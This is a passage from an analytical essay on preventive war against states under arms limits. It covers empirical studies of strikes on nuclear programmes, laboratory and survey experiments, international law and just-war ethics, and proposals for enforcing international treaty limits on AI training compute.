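The finding about autocracies is also hard to interpret. Every strike on a state without nuclear weapons targeted a non-democracy, although several democracies had considered building the bomb. Fuhrmann thinks that autocrats frighten other governments more because courts, legislatures and voters restrain them less. But three of the four democracies he names (Australia, Britain and France) were American allies, and those alliances may explain equally well why they were not attacked. States have also considered attacking democracies, as Egypt did with Israel and Pakistan did with India.

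Bas and Coe tested their own model against past cases. According to their summary, which the Rising Powers Initiative reproduces, a nuclear programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most of the outcomes, contrary to earlier studies. The two results may be compatible, since a history of violence could determine which programmes a state worries about, and a programme's progress could determine when the state acts. A treaty limit can slow or reveal progress, but it can't change past violence or make the limited party a democracy.

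### Whether the attacks delayed a bomb

Fuhrmann and Kreps also examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective because attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were.

The conclusion about peacetime attacks rests on two cases. The effect of the Osirak attack is disputed, since Iraq responded by expanding its programme in secret. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but it had depended on North Korean help, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that each country had concentrated its facilities in one place and relied on foreign suppliers, whereas Iran had spread its facilities out and had the expertise to rebuild them.

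They also found that attacks succeeded when the attacker struck long before the target was close to a bomb, which is when international law is least likely to permit an attack. A party that enforces a treaty limit by force has a better case for attacking if it waits for clear evidence of a breach, but by then the programme may be too large and dispersed to destroy.

### Limits and the selection problem

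Treaty membership is not among the three factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified, but Fuhrmann's list of cases allows a crude comparison between members and non-members. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the only states without nuclear weapons whose nuclear facilities others have bombed are Iraq, Iran and Syria, all of which were members. Pakistan, India and South Africa were outside the treaty, and their enemies considered attacking them but did not.

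The record of attacks does not show that joining the treaty either invites or prevents attack. Almost every state has joined, so almost any target would be a member, and the three members that other states bombed were all in a region with repeated wars. Well over a hundred members have never suffered an attack on a nuclear facility, but most of them never had a programme that anyone wanted to bomb.

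Comparing rivals with and without treaty limits raises a selection problem. If states accept limits mainly where attack was already unlikely, peace under a limit is weak evidence that the limit prevented an attack. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of rivals. In 800 of them the rivalry is mild and the chance of an attack is 1%. In the other 200 it is bitter and the chance is 20%. Suppose also that limits do not affect these chances, and that 720 of the mild pairs but only 40 of the bitter ones agree to a limit.

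| | With a limit | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mild rivalries | 720 | 80 |
| Bitter rivalries | 40 | 160 |
| Expected attacks | 15.2 | 32.8 |
| Attack rate | 2.0% | 13.7% |

Attacks are about seven times as common without a limit, although the limits have no effect on them. A researcher who compared only equally hostile pairs of rivals would find no difference in attack rates between those with a limit and those without.

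Selection can also make useful limits look harmful. Victors impose limits on the enemies they fear most, so most rivalries in a sample of imposed limits would be bitter. If 160 of the bitter pairs and 40 of the mild ones had limits, the attack rate would be 16.2% with a limit and about 2% without one, and the limits would appear to cause attacks. A study that mixed the Versailles limits with the Non-Proliferation Treaty could therefore find almost any effect, depending on how many of each it included.

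The same problem affects research on whether states comply with treaty limits. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) seeks to explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has near-universal membership and high compliance despite repeated warnings of its collapse. Compliance could be high because most members never wanted nuclear weapons. To address this possibility, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) used states' behaviour towards other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

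If this is right, the treaty removes some of the power shifts that might have provoked an attack, which is indirect evidence that it prevents preventive wars. It doesn't show that a member is safer than an equally feared non-member with the same programme. Testing that would require pairs of states with similar rivalries and programmes, only one of which was bound by a treaty limit. There have been so few attacks that such pairs hardly exist.

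### Preventive war in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who faces which situation. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 students in Nanjing play a simplified version of Fearon's model. The instructions called the players Person A and Person B, and Person B chose whether to "accept" or "reject" an offer, so the students never had to say they were starting a war.

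The game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player offers the declining player a share, and the declining player accepts or attacks. An attack ends the game, and the winner takes all 20 tokens, even if the players had already divided the first 10. Each side loses 5 tokens for fighting. In the basic version, the declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

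Attacking at once is therefore worth an average of 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. Peace guarantees that player at most 10, because even a rising player who offers all 10 tokens in the first stage has no reason to offer any in the second. Theory thus predicts that the declining player will always attack.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. In one version, the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage was only 70%. In others, the rising player could make a binding offer for the second stage, the two players could exchange messages for two minutes before each round, or the same pair played together throughout. Two more versions set the cost of fighting at 9 tokens and 1 token. Everyone played 20 rounds.

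| Version | Average value of attacking | Theory predicts | Attack rate | Attack rate when offered all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller power shift | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding offers | 11 | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Messages | 11 | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner | 11 | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| High cost | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Low cost | 15 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

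Players attacked in 27% to 44% of rounds in the three versions where theory predicted peace, partly because many players didn't offer as much as the theory assumes. With binding offers, for example, a total of 11 tokens across the two stages should have been enough to prevent an attack. Players offered less than this 42% of the time, and the other player then attacked in about 60% of cases. Even after offers of 11 or more, the other player attacked in 32% of cases.

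The stakes were small. Five tokens were worth one yuan, and in the first three versions the students earned an average of about $10 for an hour. In the basic version, attacking was worth on average one token (about three American cents) more than accepting a full offer, but carried a 20% chance of losing 5 tokens, so a cautious player could reasonably accept the certain 10 tokens instead.

The last column of the table shows how players responded to the incentive to attack. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, attacking was worth 3 fewer tokens than accepting in the high-cost version (attack rate 8%), 1 fewer with the smaller power shift (25%), 1 more in the basic version (47%) and 5 more in the low-cost version (65%). The attack rate rose gradually with the incentive, rather than jumping from zero to 100% once attacking was worth more than accepting. If governments behave similarly,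 a treaty that makes attack only slightly worse than peace will still leave a considerable risk, and a safe limit has to be well below the ceiling that the models give.

Fairness also mattered. In the high-cost version, declining players should have accepted an offer of 7 tokens, but they often rejected anything less than 10, half of the total. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these players were willing to lose tokens to teach the other player a lesson. It seems to have worked, since offers then settled at 10 and attacks almost disappeared in the later rounds. Some other attacks also had little to do with prevention. In the basic version, players who had kept the peace in the first stage attacked 11% of the time in the second, when they were weak and fighting never paid.

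### Promises and conversation

In every version, the rising player announced a plan for the second stage. As Fearon's account predicts, a non-binding plan had no detectable effect on whether the other player attacked.

Making the plan binding reduced attacks by only about 12 percentage points. It helped declining players more than expected, raising their earnings from 10.2 tokens in the basic version to 11.8, because rising players often offered more than they had to. Rising players earned about the same as before (3.6 tokens against 3.7), so they would have had much less reason to propose a limit than Chadefaux's rising state, which keeps the gain from avoiding war.

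Conversation reduced attacks by more than binding offers did. The messages were not binding, so under the theory they should have made no difference. Many pairs used them to agree on an equal split, often 5 tokens in each stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 about 66% of the time in the basic version but only 31% of the time after exchanging messages. Those who accepted were trusting the other player to pay the second 5 when it no longer had to. A promise made in conversation may therefore have influenced players in a way that the formal announcement did not.

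Keeping the same partner also reduced fighting on average, but pairs that had fought in earlier rounds were more likely to fight again. Earlier experiments on bargaining and conflict gave mixed results about promises. According to Abbink and colleagues, one found that side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding, while another found that a coin toss could reduce conflict even though neither player had to accept the result.

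A 2011 experiment by Dustin Tingley used a game with no fixed last round and varied how much the future was worth to the players. Preventive wars were more common when the future was worth more. This supports one of the models' less intuitive predictions, that patient states are more likely to attack.

No version of the Nanjing experiment limited the rising player's strength as a treaty would. In theory, a partial limit would not remove the incentive to attack in this game. If a treaty held the rising player's second-stage chance of winning to 25% instead of 70%, the declining player could expect 20 × 0.75 − 5 = 10 tokens from a war in the second stage. That is no more than it could get from a full first offer, and attacking at once would still be worth 11. Peace would be worth as much as war only if the treaty kept the rising player's chance at 20%, preventing any shift in power.

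This is much stricter than in the running example, where the rising state's chance of winning could grow from 30% to 60%. The difference arises because a second-stage war in the laboratory game cancels whatever the declining player received in the first stage. The researchers suggest letting power depend on earlier bargains in future experiments. This would be a step towards testing Chadefaux's argument that states can bargain over power itself.

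### Public support for a strike

Unlike experiments in which students divide tokens, survey experiments ask participants to think about killing people, though only hypothetically. For *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain and the United States whether their own country should attack the nuclear facilities of an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Different participants read different descriptions of the unnamed country.

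Describing the target country as a democracy reduced support for a strike by about 13 percentage points in Britain and 11 in the United States. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking one. Their beliefs about the strike's cost or chance of success explained much less of the drop in support.

Tomz and Weeks did not vary whether the country had broken a treaty. An experiment could separate the effect of a breach from that of the weapon by describing to some respondents a state that is a year from a bomb and has never promised not to build one, and to others a state that is equally close but is violating an agreement. If support for a strike is higher in the second group, the breach itself matters to people. A third group could read about a state that is keeping to its limit but could build a bomb quickly once the limit expires, which would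 test whether compliance protects a state from public hostility.

Public opinion also constrains some governments far more than others, as the contrast between Rome and interwar Britain showed.

### Where the results agree and clash

The surveys support the finding that autocracies are more likely to be targets, and they suggest that voters' preferences are one reason. They also weaken the objection that alliances explain the pattern, because Tomz and Weeks varied whether a country was described as an ally independently of whether it was described as a democracy. But voters' preferences can't explain why one autocracy would attack another, as Iraq did when it bombed Iran's reactor.

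The counts and the laboratory game both suggest that larger power shifts bring more attacks, but their evidence differs. Bell and Johnson looked at how strong a rival would become. Abbink and colleagues made the shift smaller by improving the rising player's chances in the first stage, which also made an immediate attack less likely to succeed.

The findings conflict most clearly on whether expected losses deter attacks. In the laboratory, raising the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 9 cut the attack rate by more than half. But Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes, and concern about international condemnation did not appear to either.

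Individual cases match the experimental results more closely. Fuhrmann reports that the United States decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. India decided against attacking Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor partly because he expected a severe political backlash.

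One possible explanation is that Fuhrmann and Kreps's data include attacks that states considered and then rejected. Where an analysis treats these the same way as actual attacks, a state that gives up its plan for fear of retaliation still counts as evidence of willingness to attack. Some states may also be so deterred that they never seriously consider a strike, and so don't appear among the positive cases. And states with the most to fear from a rival may be willing to accept severe consequences from attacking, which would make those consequences look unimportant even if they influenced every decision.

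The disagreement matters most when a treaty requires the limited party to give up the weapons it would use to retaliate. If the laboratory result applies to such treaties, disarming makes that party a more attractive target. But if the statistical result applies, the party loses little protection by disarming, because an enemy that was frightened enough would have attacked anyway.

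## Whether a breach gives a right to attack, in law and ethics

Rome justified its attack on Carthage by citing a broken treaty, and the United States and Britain justified their 2003 invasion of Iraq in much the same way. Modern international law gives the other parties several remedies for a breach, but war is almost never one of them.

### The law on force

The UN Charter of 1945 bans states from threatening or using force against each other, with two exceptions, neither of which mentions broken treaties. The Security Council can authorise force in response to a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 51, a state can also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", alone or with allies, until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

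Lawyers have long argued about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. Those who think it may act first usually begin with an 1837 incident in which British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes two further conditions: the state must have no other means of redress, and its response must be no larger than the danger requires.

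An attack on a rival that is secretly a year from a bomb would plainly fail Webster's test. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, notes that many legal scholars read Article 51 literally and reject even pre-emption, and he says it is uncontroversial that preventive war is illegal. But views on what counts as imminent are still changing, especially where terrorists or weapons of mass destruction are involved, according to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook. Some governments now argue that a state may use its last real chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off. The Bush administration went further. According to Just Security, its position was that the United States could strike before a threat was fully formed, even if an attack was relatively unlikely.

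### What a breach permits

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the usual remedies for a broken treaty. A breach is material if a party wrongly repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. Under Article 60, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others can generally do this only by unanimous agreement. But one of them alone can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example.

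Suspending a treaty frees the injured state from its obligations under that treaty, but not from the ban on force, which comes from the UN Charter and customary law. When the United States concluded that Russia had broken the 1987 missile treaty, it could claim the right to build the same kind of missiles, but not to attack Russia's.

Suspending one's own obligations in response to a breach works reasonably well when a treaty binds both sides. Under a one-sided limit, the enforcing party has very little to suspend. If Iran breaks its promise not to build a bomb, the United States gains nothing from being released to build bombs, because it is already free to build them. The United States can withhold trade or nuclear cooperation, and it can go to the Security Council, where another permanent member may veto any action.

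### Osirak and the value of good standing

Israel defended its 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor as self-defence. It argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, and that a self-defence rule from the age of steamboats could not apply to a weapon that might destroy Israel in one attack.

All 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487 (1981), which condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. The resolution noted that Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the IAEA had found these satisfactorily applied to date. Israel had not joined the treaty. The Council also decided that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear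 facilities to the IAEA, but it imposed no penalty.

The point about the safeguards system is a good one, because governments have less reason to admit inspectors if their neighbours may bomb them anyway. Israel's best reply is that Iraq's clean record "to date" did not show what it would do later, and in 1990 Iraq did plan to divert safeguarded fuel. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government considered the raid unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that view, a similar raid after failed negotiations might have been lawful.

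The Council never had to decide whether a breach by Iraq would have changed its verdict. The closest case is the undeclared Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The Council did not condemn that raid, and in 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance. But Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, so other governments could easily avoid taking a position.

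### The revival argument

The most developed legal argument for attacking a state over a breach was made for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In November 1990 the Security Council passed Resolution 678, which authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 then made the 1991 ceasefire conditional on Iraq's acceptance of disarmament. The argument is that the ceasefire only suspended the 1990 authority to use force, so a material breach of the ceasefire terms could revive it. In November 2002 the Council found Iraq in material breach, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of serious consequences. The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told Parliament on 17 March 2003 that this was enough to revive the authority to use force.

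The argument has some basis in the older law of war. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, if one side seriously violates an armistice, the other may denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, resume fighting immediately. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, also set a more recent precedent when he accepted a similar justification for the January 1993 air strikes on Iraq. Some Security Council members wanted the 2002 resolution to require a second vote before any use of force, but they settled for a promise that the Council would meet to consider the situation.

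Opponents reply that in 1990 the Council authorized a coalition to use force to free Kuwait. The Council itself set the terms of the ceasefire, and in Resolution 687 it reserved decisions on further steps for itself. In 2002 the American ambassador told Council members that the new resolution contained no "hidden triggers", and some voted for it on that understanding.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US and British governments disagreed about who could declare a breach. The US government thought any member state could, while Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, thought only the Security Council could. In confidential advice on 7 March, he wrote that a second resolution would be the safest legal course. He thought there was a reasonable case for using force without one, but was not confident that a court would accept it. He left these doubts out of his public statement ten days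 later.

The opponents of the revival argument have the better case. If the argument were right, a few states could restart a war twelve years after a ceasefire, even though most of the Security Council wanted inspections to continue. The argument also depends on an earlier authorisation of force and a conditional ceasefire, so it can't be used against a state that breaks an ordinary arms treaty.

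### The attacks on Iran

In June 2025 Israel argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it in 2024 and supplied weapons to militias that attacked it. Israel also claimed that striking then was its last chance to stop an imminent nuclear threat. The United States described its own strikes as collective self-defence on Israel's behalf.

If the conflict was already under way, Israel did not need to show that a new attack was imminent before each operation. Iran had also threatened Israel for decades and was close to having material for a bomb. But the two countries had stopped their direct exchanges of fire months earlier, in 2024, and it is hard to call an Iranian attack imminent when, as far as American intelligence could tell, Iran had not decided to make the weapon.

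Iran's breaches add little to the legal case for attacking it. The IAEA board's finding of non-compliance mostly concerned old sites, and the prescribed next step was a report to the Security Council. Iran's 60% enriched uranium was far more dangerous, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no cap on enrichment. The 2015 nuclear deal set one, but its negotiators framed the deal as a set of political commitments, and the United States had abandoned it. The UN sanctions that returned in September 2025 did not authorise force either, and Russia and China denied that the sanctions had returned.

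Imminence is harder to argue for the attack of February 2026, because Iran was not known to be enriching uranium by then. A defender of the attack could say that the ceasefire had only paused the war, and that Iran was keeping inspectors away from its uranium. Those arguments might support a strike on the uranium. They do much less to justify trying to bring down the government, one of Trump's stated aims, because force in self-defence has to be proportionate to the danger.

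### Leaving the treaty

If Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X, arguments based on breach would be even weaker. Each member judges for itself whether its reasons for leaving are good enough. After giving three months' notice, it can build a bomb without violating the treaty, although it remains responsible for earlier breaches. In 2003, North Korea claimed that it had to wait only one more day to leave, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before it took effect.

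If only a breach made an attack permissible, a state could remove the justification for one by giving notice of withdrawal from the treaty before it built a bomb, even though its neighbours would be in just as much danger. The Security Council can respond in such a case because it can treat even a lawful withdrawal as a threat to the peace. A state acting alone would have to justify an attack as self-defence.

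### Wars against people who have not yet attacked

Moral philosophers have mostly asked whether the danger can justify a war, regardless of what treaties permit. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer replaced the strict test of imminence with what he called sufficient threat. The rival must have shown an intent to injure and be actively preparing to act on it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel's situation in 1967 met this standard, but that a rival's growing strength alone would not. A secret breach is often good evidence of preparation but weaker evidence of intent to injure, since a state may also cheat out of fear.

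In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban accepts that it is sometimes better to fight now than later, but he rejects a general rule allowing preventive war because of what would happen if states generally followed it. The rule would have permitted either superpower to strike first in the Cold War whenever it saw an opening. Luban argues that leaders can't accurately estimate distant threats, and that once a war had begun nobody could find out whether their estimates had been right. The rule would also create new threats. If India may attack Pakistan on a guess about Pakistan's future conduct, India is already a danger to Pakistan, which then has a reason to attack first.

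Luban makes an exception for rogue states, which he defines as militaristic states with an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to do harm. His main example is Hitler's Germany. He treats an attack by such a state as imminent if it is very likely (perhaps 80%), even if it is not close in time. But a government can't meet this threshold by adding up small risks over many years. A 10% chance of attack each year amounts to about 80% after 15 years (0.9^15 ≈ 0.2), yet a rival with a 10% chance of attacking this year probably doesn't intend to attack. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, use a model of states' decisions to argue that the law should sometimes allow earlier self-defence against rogue states.

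Only the likely victim can use Luban's exception. He thinks that if Iraq had really been building new weapons in 2003, Iran or Israel might have had a right to attack it, but the United States and Britain would not. This is a problem for treaties, because the states strong enough to punish a breach are often not the ones in danger.

A treaty limit suggests a narrower rule that avoids some of Luban's objections. States might permit preventive force only against a party that independent inspectors had found in serious breach. The rule would exclude most rivals as targets, and a party bound by the limit could protect itself by complying. Inspectors would be judging what the party had built, which is easier than judging what it will do. They still couldn't determine whether it meant to attack anyone, so the rule would permit some wars against states that only wanted to deter their enemies.

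McMahan is more concerned with the people whom a preventive war would kill. He imagines a five-year-old whose rare combination of genes gives him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. Locking the child away might be necessary, but it would wrong him, because he has done nothing to lose his rights, and society would owe him compensation. Most soldiers attacked in a preventive war are in a similar position. Their government may not have told them of any plan to attack, and some will have left the army before it could be carried out.

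McMahan thinks that people can become liable to attack before they attack anyone. Suppose a violent man holds his wife captive for the two days before he leaves on military service, and she has good reason to think he will kill her before he goes. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, but together with the threat to her life, it might. McMahan thinks a treaty breach can work in the same way. If Iraq had kept a large arsenal in 2003, it would have violated the ceasefire terms and made a later unjust attack possible. War might then have been a proportionate response to the breach and the future threat combined, even if it was disproportionate to the breach alone.

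For McMahan, the breach must contribute to the feared harm. He notes that the husband wouldn't make himself liable by cheating on his taxes. Iraq's real breaches in 2003 were mostly missing records and missiles that slightly exceeded the range limit, and these contributed little to the catastrophe the invaders feared. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% fits McMahan's condition much better than the old traces that the IAEA's board complained about, though it matters whether the cap still bound Iran after the United States had left the deal.

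He also defends the Osirak raid as a response to something like a conspiracy to attack Israel. Part of his case is that the raid caused no casualties, but most accounts report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician died. This doesn't refute his argument, but it means that the problem he raises about killing people who have done nothing wrong applies to Osirak too. He thinks preventive war can be just in principle but almost never is in practice.

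### Making the attacker answer for its claims

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, think that institutions could make preventive force acceptable. Their scheme works as follows:

1. A state that wants to attack signs a contract with a diverse group of other states and presents its evidence to the Security Council.
2. It agrees in advance that an impartial body will investigate afterwards.
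3. The investigators judge whether the claims were accurate and the force was proportionate. If they find against the attacker, it faces penalties. States that blocked a justified attack can face penalties too.
4. If the Council refuses permission, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has similar rules.

They also considered how to make a powerful state pay. It could put money into escrow before the war, as the United States and Iran did with disputed assets in 1981. The Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the investigation as procedural, so that the attacker could not veto them.

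This scheme suits treaty breaches better than preventive war in general, because investigators can often establish whether a country had forbidden weapons, as the Iraq Survey Group did, but not whether it would have attacked in ten years' time. However, the states most able to start preventive wars have the least reason to sign up. In the later *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane are sceptical of letting a coalition of democracies authorise force, which their earlier scheme allowed. They prefer to let a state choose in advance who may intervene on its territory, and in what circumstances.

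### Consent, coercion and compliance

A state could consent in an arms treaty to the use of force against it, as has been discussed for coups and massacres, and some AI proposals would include force as a last resort. Accepting a limit does not by itself imply this consent. Governments that wanted to permit force have generally written that permission into the treaty. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, for example, Germany accepted that France could in some circumstances use force against a flagrant breach of the demilitarised Rhineland.

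Even written consent to enforcement can be dangerous for the state that gives it. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take action to restore Cyprus's constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a Greek-backed coup, and its troops are still there. The treaty did not clearly say that "action" included force, and the invasion divided the island instead of restoring the constitutional order. A state that consents to enforcement therefore needs to specify who decides that a breach has occurred, how much force is allowed and when it has to stop.

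The argument that a state consented to its limit is weakest when a victor imposed the limit. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by force that violated the principles of the UN Charter. This rule doesn't help a defeated aggressor like Iraq, whose limits came from the Security Council after a lawful war. Morally, Iraq's acceptance under threat counts for little, but Iraq had another reason to comply. It had just invaded Kuwait, which was entitled to some protection against a second invasion. An imposed limit justified this way should last only as long as the danger does, and it can't require the limited state to put up with attacks by others. Carthage broke its treaty by trying to stop Massinissa from taking its land, and that breach was a very poor reason for Rome to destroy the city.

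Every state has a legal right not to be attacked, whether or not it has signed an arms treaty, but complying with one strengthens its moral claim. A state that gives up weapons in return for a promise of safety has made itself easier to attack because it trusted the other side. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia's invasion broke that promise as well as the UN Charter.

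Complying with the treaty doesn't protect a state that is secretly planning an unjust attack with the weapons it is allowed to keep. But a state that will merely become stronger once the limit expires is doing what the enforcing party agreed to. The enforcing party can offer something in return for an extension, and refusing that offer isn't a breach either.

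## Proposals to limit AI development by agreement and to enforce the limits

No binding international agreement limits how capable an AI system may be. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement between the United States and China.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit capabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary promises that no other party can enforce. They said they would publish risk thresholds and would not develop a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

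Some domestic laws go further. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the calculations a computer performs), but it doesn't forbid such models. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls limit a rival's capabilities, but China never agreed to them, and the United States has promised it nothing in return.

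The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. IFP, another Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that summer, but Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reports that China also hopes to build alternative institutions.

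### From a call for airstrikes to a draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known early call to use force to uphold a limit on AI. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he argued that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would probably kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a ceiling on the compute anyone could use, and tracking of all chips sold. He wrote that the countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it, which would not be bound by its limits, built a large cluster of chips.

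Researchers at the same institute later drafted a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. By superintelligence they mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their limits on training are as follows:

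| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Companies have already trained models above the main limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models, but the limits are meant to prevent anyone from training better ones.

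Anyone whose AI chips are together more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). A data centre with 10,000 would take just over two days. Inspectors would therefore have to watch large data centres continuously, but would usually only need to check that small clusters stay small.

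The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, the 16 unmonitored chips could take under three weeks to train a model as capable as one that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today, so a fixed ceiling on compute would limit very little. The draft therefore bans or controls work on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites and on faster AI chips, with exceptions for uses such as medical diagnosis.

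### Who would inspect, and who could refuse

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body would monitor compliance, and either country could veto its decisions. Both countries would also do their own verification, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned.

Full disclosure to both governments makes it hard for the technical body to hide a breach, but it gives up the protection that Coe and Vaynman thought a third-party inspector could offer by reporting only whether a state had complied. Each power would learn where the other's data centres are and could use that information to target them. But the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, and inspectors visiting a suspected secret site would pass on only what concerns the agreement.

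If someone reports a secret site, the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. But the Council has to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The draft would therefore be less effective at restraining these two states, which are the most able to build superintelligence, than at restraining others. A government that blocked an inspection would still face spying and suspicion from the other. It could also be attacked, because the draft does not require the Council's consent for an attack.

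### Protective actions

The ordinary procedure for a suspected breach is fast by arms control standards. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Article XII allows any party to take such action if it has credible evidence that a state or company is trying, or imminently intends, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The permitted means include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attack on AI hardware. Force is a last resort, but in an emergency a party can skip sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat has gone. It may not use the attack to change a regime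 or take territory. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

This is much clearer than the Cyprus treaty of 1960, which left open whether "action" included force. However, three parts of the clause cause difficulty:

- *Proof of intent.* By definition, anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that broke the limit to save money would legally be in the same position as one trying to take over the world, although the response must still be proportionate.
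- *Outsiders.* The clause covers states that never joined. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state outside it, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, but an attack on a training run that might become dangerous in a few years would be preventive in most cases, even though they call it pre-emptive.
- *Review.* The Council reviews each attack afterwards. If it has to be unanimous, as it does for its other decisions, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

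Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 attacks on Iran as precedents. Neither is evidence that the ban on regime change would hold, because the bombing of Iraq also hit Saddam's regime, and the attacks on Iran were followed by a war meant partly to bring down its government.

The draft treaty has no expiry date, and leaving it would be much harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. This removes the advantage of withdrawing before breaking the limit. But a state could never regain the freedom it gives up by joining, which could deter the governments whose membership matters most.

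Scher and colleagues also mention ways to enforce the limits through hardware. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. This would partly answer Iklé's objection that states catch violators but don't punish them, because disabling chips is far less drastic than bombing them. But either side could use the switches even if the other had kept to the agreement, so they would worsen the assurance problem.

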